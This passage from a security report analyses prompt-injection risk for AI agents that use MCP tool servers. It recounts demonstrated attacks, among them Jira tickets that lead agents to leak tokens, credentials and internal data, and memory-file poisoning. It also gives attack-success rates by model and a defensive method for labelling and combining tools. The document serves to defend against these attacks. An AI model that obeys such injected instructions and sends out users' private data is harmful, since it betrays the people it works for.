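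The following month, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrated a similar leak at the security company Cato Networks. An outsider with no access to the MCP server submitted a support ticket through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. When a support engineer used an AI tool to process the ticket, the agent followed the outsider's instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. One server was again enough because, as Willison observes, it could read private data, take in public issues and post replies to them.

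Waizel and colleagues also describe, without demonstrating it, an attack that starts from a business partner's compromised email account. The attacker plants a request that makes the agent comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a page the attacker controls. An employee who follows the link picks up malware. The agent discloses nothing, so a reviewer who looked only for leaks of private data would miss the attack. In a note published since, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products a "customer-elected action" and lists precautions that may reduce the risk.

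The third case, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (Marina Simakov, August 2025), needed the combination of a Jira server that brought in the attacker's text and Cursor's access to the developer's files and the web. Many companies automatically turn customers' emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider could reach the agent by writing to a support address. With Cursor set to run tools without asking, a ticket led it to find a login token in the code repository and send it out. In a second test, the agent found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer and prepared to send them. It stopped there only because the researcher had turned off automatic running as a precaution.

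Neither a review of the Jira server alone nor a list of the role's tool servers could have revealed the access to the developer's files, because the editor supplied it. The set *R* of existing tools therefore has to include whatever the host can do by itself.

Cursor told Zenity Labs that the issue was known, and that users should review each MCP server before installing it and use only servers that access trusted content. This server-by-server review is hard to apply here. Jira is an established product, so a reviewer could easily approve it without asking who can write a ticket.

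All three cases are demonstrations by companies that sell security products, and none is a known theft. They are good evidence that such leaks are possible but little evidence of how often they happen. They may also exaggerate the share of leaks that need only one server, because a flaw in one vendor's server is easier to report and publicize than a leak across several vendors' products, for which no single vendor is clearly responsible. In a July 2025 blog post collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison wrote that most MCP attacks of this type depend on users combining servers, and he treated GitHub's and Supabase's servers as notable for needing no combination.

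### Attack trials on ten tool chains

A role can have all three parts and still resist a particular attack. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten chains, each made of one U, one P and one O tool from popular servers. They built nine by randomly combining tools from different servers and took the tenth from a single Microsoft 365 server. In each trial, a user asked Cursor for something routine, such as fetching a web page, and the page or message it read contained an instruction to collect private data and send it away. Cursor ran without asking for approval.

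The paper emphasises that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded overall. The chain combining a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked data in eight of its ten trials, and the Microsoft 365 server did so in three. A chain that scraped a web page, looked up a work plan and created a folder in a record collector's catalogue failed in all ten.

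Zhao and colleagues attribute that failure to the tools being largely unrelated, which made it hard to lead the model naturally from one to the next. This is plausible, but they did not measure relatedness, and ten chains are too few to establish a pattern. A chain that fetched a page, read an Excel spreadsheet and created a document in the office suite Feishu succeeded six times. An approver should not assume that unrelated tools are safe together.

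The 36% figure comes from tests in which the team chose the tools and wrote the attack texts, and no user could intervene, so it is not the probability that a role will leak. Several chains also ended in a Slack message, a Notion page or a project tracker entry, which an outsider can read only if the organisation's settings allow it. But a real attacker can try more than once. If a chain leaks in two trials out of ten and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in ten attempts is 89%.

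The choice of model made a large difference. The team ran one chain (the fetcher, the file reader and Gmail) with three attack texts in up to five host applications, five times each.

| Model | Leaks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| Cursor's Auto setting | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

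The host application could also matter. GPT-4.1 leaked in 9 of 15 trials in OpenAI's Codex but in 3 of 60 across the other four hosts, although Zhao and colleagues describe each model's behaviour as similar across hosts.

### Why zero leaks in 75 trials is weak evidence

The two zeros at the bottom of the table are an improvement over the older models, but they don't rule out a risk large enough to matter. Zero successes in 75 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% (at 95% confidence). These trials were not independent, because they used only three texts. Repeating a text that the model recognises doesn't show that it would recognise a new one, and an attacker who fails with three texts will try others.

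*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had all failed in the smaller test, succeeded 1.0% of the time in this one. At that rate, 75 independent attempts would all fail 47% of the time, so the two results do not conflict.

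Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers had not run out of ideas by the end. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final analysis and never in the other 24. Its 0.5% is an average across these scenarios, not the chance that each message from a stranger will take over an agent.

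The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They could see the conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Real attackers would have to guess more, but they could practise on other systems first. When the organisers replayed the 44 attacks from a selected set that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models.

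Repeated attempts also raise the success rate against a strong model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for a version of Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63.0% suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks but not others, and an approver can't easily know which kind will be used against a role.

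### Newer models and attackers who adapt

Fixed tests can make a defence look far better than it is against an adaptive attacker, who changes the text after seeing how the target responded. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), raising attack success rates from near zero in some cases to over 90%.

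Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind ran the same kind of test on current models. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated fields. The user's task needs tools from only one field, and the attacker tries to make the agent call a particular tool from the other. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make an agent that is booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could test up to 320 texts per scenario.

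Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, and in 66 when they used all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 scenarios at 150 attempts and 10 at 320. Three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each resisted in only one scenario at 320 attempts.

Argon's figure of 87 came from tests in which Argon also ran the attacking agents. When three smaller Gemini models ran the attacks instead, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. An evaluator with only the smaller models could have concluded that the problem was solved. Any reported resistance rate therefore depends on the attacker, and attackers will also have access to better models.

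These results also suggest that unrelated tools can be unsafe together. Every scenario paired unrelated fields, yet the strongest attackers succeeded against the best model in a third of the scenarios. The attacks were simpler than in the census trials because the agent had to make only one unwanted call instead of two in sequence. Even so, the attackers could often present the extra call as a step the user's task required.

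The tests left out some protection that a deployed agent would have. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini models' external defences, and their attacks asked for harmless actions, so a model's refusal to do damage could not block them. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. They recommend several layers of defence rather than a hardened model alone.

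Newer models are not always better at resisting attacks. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in files an agent keeps between sessions. The mean success rate was 22.5% against GPT-5.2 and 41.6% against the later GPT-5.5. Against Claude Opus 4.7 the mean was 18.3%, but results varied widely by condition: the attack never worked in nine conditions and worked 70% to 80% of the time in the other three.

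More realistic figures may come soon. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026 and has since begun a public bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy.

### Better models or fewer permissions

Some developers now think their models and the checks around them can handle the trifecta. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, software decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. Willison reports that Anthropic's evidence came from Trajectory Labs, a company it had hired, which made 720 attempted attacks across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. An Anthropic employee wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the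 lethal trifecta".

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid developers. Each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. This is a good argument for automated checks if the alternative is a person clicking "allow" all day, but auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

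Willison would like to believe the result on injection but wants independent confirmation. He also gives an example in which the model's judgement might not help. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup step, which runs a program that steals the data. A competent developer might do the same, so the agent may have nothing suspicious to refuse.

The argument for restricting permissions does not depend on how often injected instructions fool the model, because a role with no outbound route cannot leak data. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. The company says injected text can still enter the conversation and make an answer wrong.

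Permissions have also failed when they left open a way to send data out that nobody had recognised. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections only to approved addresses, but one of those was Anthropic's own service. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an agent could upload the user's files there to an attacker's account. In July, Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links it chose to follow, despite a rule against visiting addresses the model had made up. In both cases, how well the permissions limited harm depended on how completely the outbound routes had been identified. But this kind of gap can be pinpointed, and Anthropic closed the second one by removing the ability to follow those links. No comparable change to a model would guarantee that it will refuse the next attack.

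On present evidence, better models reduce the number of successful attacks, but rules about combinations are still needed. When a job can be done without one part of the trifecta, removing that part protects better than any model's resistance can. When the job needs all three parts, as the supplier-invoice agent's does for unusual queries, the model's resistance helps keep the remaining risk tolerable, and a stronger model is worth paying for.

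The approver also has to consider that the model behind a role may change. Cursor's Auto setting, which lets the editor choose the model, leaked in 9 of 15 trials on the same chain that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every time. If someone approved that combination because of Sonnet's record, the role would lose that protection as soon as the host switched to a weaker model, even if its tools stayed the same.

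## How to record what each tool can read, send and change

Before checking how a role's tools combine, an approver needs a record of what each tool can do. The letters introduced earlier are enough for this: U (untrusted content), P (private data), O (outbound) and C (state-changing).

### The labelling procedure

The first time, the approver has to label every server already in the role as well as the new one.

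1. Request the tool list with the role's own credentials and write down every tool, including those the job doesn't seem to need. Add any tools that the host supplies itself, such as a code editor's access to files.
2. Mark each tool U, P, O, C or none. A tool can have several letters.
3. Note the parameters that determine where data comes from or goes to, such as a recipient, address, file path or search query, and whether the server restricts them or accepts any text.
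4. Note whose credentials the tool runs with and what they can reach.
5. Mark any tool that runs commands or code with all four letters.
6. If it is unclear whether a letter applies, write it with a question mark and count it as present.

Parameters often decide whether a letter applies. An email tool can write directly to an attacker if it accepts any recipient, but not if it can write only to the company's finance team. Hao and Tan (2026) list recipients, channels, addresses and URLs as high-risk parameters in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, a framework for testing the security of tool servers. They consider it a developer's mistake to leave these as unrestricted text. The approver should also look for secondary fields, such as CC and BCC in an email. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can access, requires an operation to declare every actual recipient, not only the main one.

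Credentials can change the label of an otherwise identical tool. A file-search tool whose token covers only a folder of published manuals is not P, but the same tool with an employee's login probably is.

A tool that runs commands needs all four letters because it can do everything an attack requires by itself. Zhao and colleagues' census of public servers included a tool called `execute-command`, and they describe how an attacker could use it to download a page containing malicious instructions, read a local file of access keys and upload the keys, each with an ordinary command. The tool could also delete files. A sandbox with no network access would prevent the upload, but the approver should record the sandbox as a separate restriction and keep all four letters. Otherwise the record will be wrong as soon as someone changes the sandbox.

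### Labels for the support role

The support role described earlier can read tickets, look up customers and write notes that only staff see. Suppose its team now asks for a messaging server so that the agent can reply to customers.

| Server | Tool | Labels | Parameters to note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets (already in the role) | `read_ticket` | U | Ticket number |
| | `search_tickets` | U | Query |
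| | `add_internal_note` | C | Ticket number, text |
| Customer database (already in the role) | `get_customer` | P | Customer number |
| | `get_orders` | P | Customer number |
| | `get_payment_history` | P | Customer number |
| Messaging (requested) | `send_email` | O, C | Recipient, copies, text |
| | `send_sms` | O, C | Phone number, text |
| | `list_templates` | None | None |

The two sending tools are marked O because the recipient may be an outsider, and C because the company cannot take back a message sent in its name. `list_templates` needs no letter as long as only staff can edit the templates. The three customer database tools use an account that can read every customer's record, so they are marked P even though each call returns only one customer's data.

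The table makes two simplifications. It doesn't count the text of tickets as private, although customers often put personal details in them and a search can return other customers' tickets. A real help desk should normally mark `read_ticket` and `search_tickets` P as well as U. The table also treats the customer database as containing no text typed by customers. If customers could add a delivery note to an order, `get_orders` might return an attacker's instruction and would need a U.

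### Tools that are easy to mislabel

`add_internal_note` is only a C tool if its notes always stay internal. If an optional argument can make a note visible to the customer, the agent can put another customer's payment history into a note and publish it, so the tool is also O. In the Atlassian attack that Cato Networks demonstrated, data left the company in much the same way, through text the agent wrote into a ticket. A tool's label has to cover everything its arguments allow, unless the server can disable some of their values.

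Tools that fetch web pages are usually both U and O, because the address they request can contain private data. The O is easy to miss. When Zhao and colleagues had a model label tools, their instructions used a tool that takes a URL and returns text as an example of U. Only six of the 487 tools they confirmed as U also counted as O. Their census therefore probably understates how many tools can send data out, and an approver who copied its labels would miss the leak in the earlier web-page example.

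The word "read" or "search" in a tool's name doesn't show whether its sources are public or private. One tool in the census, `unified_search`, covers Google Scholar, web search and YouTube, and the model labelled it U. But the model's summary of the tool, "Unified search over multiple connected data sources", would fit a search of the company's shared drives equally well. A search tool that covers both kinds of source needs both U and P. The approver can find out whether a tool covers both by checking which accounts are connected to it.

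Stored text can also come from outsiders. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how information moves through agents, lists memory retrieval alongside web search and email reading as a source of content that an attacker may control. An agent that summarises a malicious page and saves the summary may read the page's instructions back a week later. Images need the same care because a model can follow instructions in a screenshot or scan. Hao and Tan say developers commonly make the mistake of filtering and logging text but leaving images unchecked.

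### Annotations that the server provides

MCP servers can attach annotations to their tools, and these are the easiest labels to obtain. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explained them in a March post. Apart from a display title, a tool can have four annotations, each true or false.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing | Relevant letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | C |
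| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | C |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | None |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | U, O |

Even accurate annotations cannot supply all the labels. None of them identifies private data, so `get_customer` would be marked read-only and closed-world, as would a tool that looks up the company's opening hours in an internal table. `openWorldHint` does not distinguish tools that bring outside text in from tools that send data out, and "outside" may mean outside the company or outside the computer, depending on where the server runs. A fetch tool can be correctly marked read-only and still send private data in the URL it requests.

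A closed-world annotation doesn't rule out U either. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives memory access as its example of a closed domain, but an agent may have copied an outsider's text into its memory.

Many servers provide no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools in a random sample from the official MCP registry had none. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none.

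*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its authors queried the registry's remote servers in July 2026 and found at least one annotation on 74.0% of 98,291 tools. But one publisher had supplied 45% of those tools and fully annotated each one. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were declared able to make destructive changes. The study did not measure how many actually can, since it did not call any of them.

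The main problem is that nobody verifies the annotations. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* applies this warning even to a tool's display title.

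An approver can still use an outside server's hints to add letters, since there is little reason to doubt a vendor that marks its own tool as destructive. A hint that would remove a letter needs independent support, because a dishonest or careless vendor would provide the same hint. The approver can reasonably place more trust in servers that the organisation runs itself. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly accepts that in-house labels can likely be trusted, but proposes certification or a restriction to trusted vendors for the rest.

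An organisation that controls both server and client can store its own U, P, O and C labels in the protocol's `_meta` field, although ordinary clients will ignore them. The standard annotations may improve later. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote, but the project's list of changes for the July 2026 revision includes no change to the annotations.

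### Labels from a language model

A language model can propose labels from the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. Zhao and colleagues gave a model all of a server's tools at once and asked which could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three reviewers then checked each answer and settled disagreements by majority vote. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the model found.

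| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| U | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| P | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| O | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

The model rarely missed a letter but added many that the reviewers rejected, including nearly one in five of its O labels. For this purpose, adding a letter is the safer error, because an unnecessary letter takes some of the approver's time, whereas a missing one can hide a leak. P had the lowest recall, probably because a short description often doesn't make clear whose data a tool reads.

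These figures probably make the model look better than it is, because the reviewers saw its summary and reasoning before they decided, and a plausible argument may have led them to accept a label too readily. The reviewers also disagreed with one another fairly often (a kappa of 0.72). An approver could reduce the model's influence by labeling the tools before looking at its answers.

The reviewers spent 71 hours checking the labels for 12,230 tools, or about 21 seconds a tool. Simple tools such as `read_file` took about 10 seconds, and complicated ones such as `unified_search` took 50 to 60. At the average rate, the median server in the random registry sample, with 8 tools, would take about three minutes, and a server at the 95th percentile, with 46 tools, would take about 16. Real approvals will take longer because the approver also has to look up credentials and parameter restrictions,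 which the census did not record.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

A label based on a tool's description can only be as accurate as that description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description. For the other 17,030, an automated checker compared the description with the code and found 1,907 mismatches, or 11.2%.

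Many of these mismatches would not cause an approver to miss a letter. In the most common type, 35.4% of the total, the description included something the code could not do. But 24.8%, or about 470 tools, had side effects that their descriptions left out, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the cities a user asks about and reports each query to an analytics service. An approver relying on its description would have no reason to mark it O or C.

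The checker used a language model to compare each tool's description with the relevant code. Shi and colleagues report that it caught 97.5% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample of 400 tools. But half of that sample came from tools the checker had flagged, and it flagged only about one in nine overall. Among the 200 sampled tools it had passed, people found 5 missed mismatches. If it missed mismatches at the same 2.5% rate across all 15,123 tools it passed, it would have missed about 380 and caught roughly 83%. That is still useful, but a pass does not prove to an approver that a description is complete.

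The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked only whether the description and code were consistent, the model caught 47% of the mismatches in the sample. When asked only whether they were inconsistent, it caught all of them but raised more false alarms. An approver who uses a model to label tools should probably ask it how a tool could send data out, rather than ask it to confirm that the tool can't.

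### Auditing the code with mcp-sec-audit

Software can also look for capabilities in code without a language model. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns such as a call that runs a system command. It can also run a server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs and record the files the server opens, the commands it runs and the network connections it makes.

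The results need translating into letters. `command_exec` means all four, `file_write` means C, and `network_outbound` is a reason to consider both U and O. `file_read` may mean P, but the software can't detect which files the organisation regards as confidential.

Huang and colleagues checked nine deliberately vulnerable servers by searching their code and by running them. The code search flagged the two written in Python but missed the seven written in JavaScript, a language it cannot yet analyse. It gave those seven a score of zero, which could be mistaken for a clean result. Running the servers flagged all nine.

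That perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. The test included no harmless servers, so it could not measure false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers, including one whose planted flaw was outdated packages, received the same risk score, so the monitor may have been recording behaviour that most JavaScript servers share. In a separate test, mcp-sec-audit flagged 367 (74.7%) of 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions.

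Approvers often cannot audit the code of a server that its vendor hosts. Trofimov and Novikov found that about half of the 18,688 servers in the official registry had a remote address. Even if a vendor publishes its code, a customer cannot easily confirm that the hosted server runs the same version. For these servers, the approver has to rely more on the vendor's documentation, the credentials and live tests.

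### Keeping the labels in a bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. Hao and Tan's Semantic MCP-BOM extends this idea to tool servers. It records each tool's description and parameters, and which parameters are high-risk. It also records whether the tool is a source of protected data, a sink that can send data or take a consequential action, or both. Other fields cover trust boundaries, input validation and audit logs.

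This format works for the labels described here, with two adjustments. P corresponds to a protected source, but O and C correspond to different kinds of sink, so the approver should keep those two separate. U needs its own entry because text from a stranger is dangerous for a different reason than a private record is.

A record can follow the format and still contain errors. Hao and Tan report that checks on the recorded fields found four types of developer mistake, including unrestricted recipients and missing logs, with an F1 score of 0.727 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The score does not measure whether the source and sink labels were right. They needed records of live runs to establish that data had passed from one tool to another, or from an image into a tool call.

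### Live tests and unconfirmed flags

A live test calls the tool and checks what happens. In the census's live tests, Zhao and colleagues planted artificial secrets where they could, so they could see in the logs whether a tool had read or sent them. The log is better evidence than the agent's own account, since Hao and Tan warn that agents can leave out or misname the tools they called.

People spent 143 hours checking these runs. Zhao and colleagues report this as 42 seconds per tool, averaged over the whole census, but only the 5,666 tools flagged from their descriptions needed a live run. Checking took about 91 seconds for each of those, not counting the time to set up accounts and servers.

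The tests confirmed 1,062 of the flagged tools and left 4,604 unconfirmed. Those 4,604 are not necessarily safe. The team lacked the accounts or databases that many servers needed, and some servers would not run reliably even when set up correctly. The team also wrote only one prompt for each suspected capability, so a tool that failed with that prompt might have worked with another.

A test can justify adding a letter much more easily than removing one. If a test message from `send_email` arrives at an outside address, the tool can send data out and gets an O. If the message doesn't arrive, the test account may have lacked permission to send. To remove the O, the approver needs to know what stops the tool from sending data out, such as a server setting that rejects every recipient outside the company, and to test that restriction with the role's own credentials.

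The same caution applies when sources disagree. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for blocking harmful data flows between agents, keeps every label that any of its sources assigns. If a vendor marks a fetch tool read-only, a language model labels it U and a code audit reports that it makes outbound connections, the approver would record U and O. Keeping every letter would eventually make almost any role look dangerous, so someone has to investigate the doubtful letters. Noting the source of each letter makes that easier, because a log of a tool sending data out deserves more weight than a model's guess from the tool's description.

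## How to check the role as it would stand after the grant

The labels describe each tool separately, but the approver must judge all of them together. A composition check therefore tests the whole role as it would stand after the grant, not just the new server.

### The check in five steps

1. Write down the outcomes the organisation forbids and, for each, the tools or labels that together make it possible. Do this before reading the request, so that nobody shapes the list to fit it.
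2. Test the new server alone.
3. Test the present role, including any tools that the host supplies.
4. Test the role and the server together.
5. Report to the approver whatever the combined test found that neither separate test did.

The findings of the separate tests still need to reach the right people. If the server alone can bring about a forbidden outcome, it can do so in any role, so whoever approves servers for the organisation needs to know. If the present role can already bring one about, refusing the new server won't fix it, so that finding should go to the role's owner. If the approver received every finding, the same warning would reappear with each request, and people who see a warning every time are likely to stop reading it.

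### Flow paths in the support role

The support role's team has asked for a messaging server, and the forbidden outcome is theft of customers' data. Each flow path for theft consists of one U tool, one P tool and one O tool, so the number of paths is the number of U tools times the number of P tools times the number of O tools.

| Set of tools | U | P | O | Flow paths | Subsets of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
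| Present role | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 64 |
| Messaging server alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 8 |
| Role after the grant | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 512 |

Neither the role nor the server has any paths on its own, but together they have 12. On one of them, the agent reads a customer's ticket (`read_ticket`) containing instructions to look up another customer's payments (`get_payment_history`) and email them to an address in the ticket (`send_email`). The three new tools also raise the number of subsets of tools from 64 to 512, but one test of the full set still covers them all.

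If *N(X)* is the number of paths in a set of tools *X*, the number that exist only because of the combination is

*N(R ∪ S)* − *N(R)* − *N(S)* = 12 − 0 − 0 = 12.

It is better to compare paths than outcomes. Suppose that `add_internal_note` has an argument that makes a note visible to the customer. The tool then counts as O, and the role already had 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 paths before anyone asked for the messaging server. After the grant it would have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, or 12 more. An approver who compared only outcomes would find nothing new, since the role could already leak, and so might approve the grant. If the role's owner later fixed the note tool, the 12 new paths would remain.

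One tool can fill two places in a path. If the team had asked for the web-page server described earlier, its single tool would be both U and O, and the role would have (2 + 1) × 3 × 1 = 9 paths. On three of them, that tool would both fetch the attacker's instruction and send the data out.

Some channels are not tools. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* counts the model's response as an outbound channel when the recipient is untrusted. If customers chat directly with the support agent, their messages are another source of untrusted text and its replies are an outbound channel. The role would then have nine paths even before the grant.

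### Running the closure algorithm

Multiplication is enough when every part of a dangerous combination is a label on some tool. If one tool can lead to another, multiplication fails and the approver needs the closure of the role's tools, meaning those tools and whatever they lead to. Spera gives an algorithm that computes the closure quickly.

The support role needs nine rules. Eight of them each map one tool to its letters, so `send_email`, for example, maps to O and C. The ninth derives a leak when U, P and O are all present. `list_templates` has no letters, so it needs no rule.

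Each rule has a counter, which starts at the number of inputs the rule needs. The program keeps a list of capabilities to process, starting with the tools the role would have after the grant. It takes one capability off the list and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds to the list any of that rule's outputs that haven't been on it before. It stops when the list is empty.

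| Capability processed | What it adds | Inputs the leak rule still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | U | 3 |
| `search_tickets` | Nothing new | 3 |
| `add_internal_note` | C | 3 |
| `get_customer` | P | 3 |
| `get_orders`, `get_payment_history` | Nothing new | 3 |
| `send_email` | O | 3 |
| `send_sms`, `list_templates` | Nothing new | 3 |
| U | Nothing new | 2 |
| C | Nothing new | 2 |
| P | Nothing new | 1 |
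| O | Leak | 0 |
| Leak | Nothing new, so the program stops | 0 |

The whole run takes eleven subtractions, one for each input of each rule. For the present role, the leak rule's counter stops at 1 because O is missing. For the messaging server alone, the counter stops at 2 because U and P are missing.

The final counters are worth keeping because a rule whose counter stops at 1 leaves the role one capability away from a forbidden outcome. Spera calls the set of such rules the closure boundary. For the support role, the owner can see from this counter that any outbound tool will complete the leak. A role whose counter stops at 2 may be no safer, since one server can supply both missing capabilities.

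Spera also claims that every safe addition to a role supplies the last missing input of some rule, but `list_templates` is a safe addition that no rule uses. A reviewer can therefore use the boundary to identify dangerous grants, but not as a list of the permitted ones.

The program can also record which rules produced a result. In this case the record has four lines: `read_ticket` gives U, `get_customer` gives P, `send_email` gives O, and U, P and O together give a leak. Spera calls such a record a derivation certificate and proposes attaching one to capabilities that an agent may acquire. It works just as well for forbidden capabilities, and an auditor can verify it months later without repeating the whole check.

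### Outcomes other than data theft

A finance team, an engineering team and a help desk will want different lists of forbidden outcomes. These four are a reasonable start for most organisations.

| Forbidden outcome | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| A stranger obtains private data | U, P and O |
| A stranger causes a deletion | U and a tool that deletes |
| One agent both creates and approves a payment | A tool that creates payments and one that approves them |
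| An agent widens its own permissions | A tool that changes permissions, approval settings or the list of servers |

The deletion rule needs a more specific label than C. The support role has two U tools and one C tool, so a rule against combining U with any C tool would flag two paths today and six after the grant, all of them involving notes or messages. A rule against combining U with tools that delete would flag none. The approver should note what each C tool does (delete, pay, publish, run code or change permissions) and write separate rules for the kinds of action that matter.

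The payment rule doesn't mention U because a payment can go wrong without a stranger being involved. Suppose a finance role can create payments, and its team asks for a server with a tool called `approve_payment`. Neither the role nor the server can complete a payment alone, but together they let an agent that has misread an invoice pay the wrong amount without anyone else checking it.

The closure algorithm does better than a path count when a tool can change permissions. *Scan Layers*, part of the documentation for a small scanner called munio, includes a critical warning for an agent that can fetch an untrusted page and then call a tool that changes its approval settings. The support role could have a similar problem if its team asked for a server with one tool, `enable_server`, which can switch on any server in the company's catalogue, including the messaging server. The role would still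 have no O tool, so the path count would remain 2 × 3 × 0 = 0.

The closure algorithm gives a different result if the approver adds a rule that `enable_server` yields every tool in the catalogue. Processing `enable_server` then adds `send_email`, which adds O, and O completes the leak. The approver would see two forbidden outcomes: the wider permissions and the theft they make possible.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

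Organisations that don't want to write their own list can start with a published rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties, and an agent should have no more than two of them within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's C includes outbound tools, so it is broader than the label C used here. In this report's labels, an agent has all three of Meta's properties if it has U, either P or access to a sensitive system, and either O or C. Every role with the lethal trifecta has all three, and so do many roles without it.

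The rule has a precedent in web browsers. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, points to a guideline that the developers of Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on, added to their documentation in 2019. Under this guideline, code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta doesn't forbid an agent with all three properties, but says it should not run autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable means of validation. A restriction can also remove a property. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads strangers' messages and a private inbox. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, it counts as lacking C. An approver can judge this from the parameter notes in the label record, such as whether a tool accepts any recipient.

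Meta applies the limit to each session, whereas a grant changes the role. An agent could hold tools for all three properties and never use them in one session. Meta also allows an agent to change partway through a session, for example from browsing the web to reading internal systems, if it loses its ability to communicate at that point. The approver cannot tell from a list of tools whether each session will stay within the limit. Unless software outside the model enforces the limit, the approver should assume that one session can use every tool in the role.

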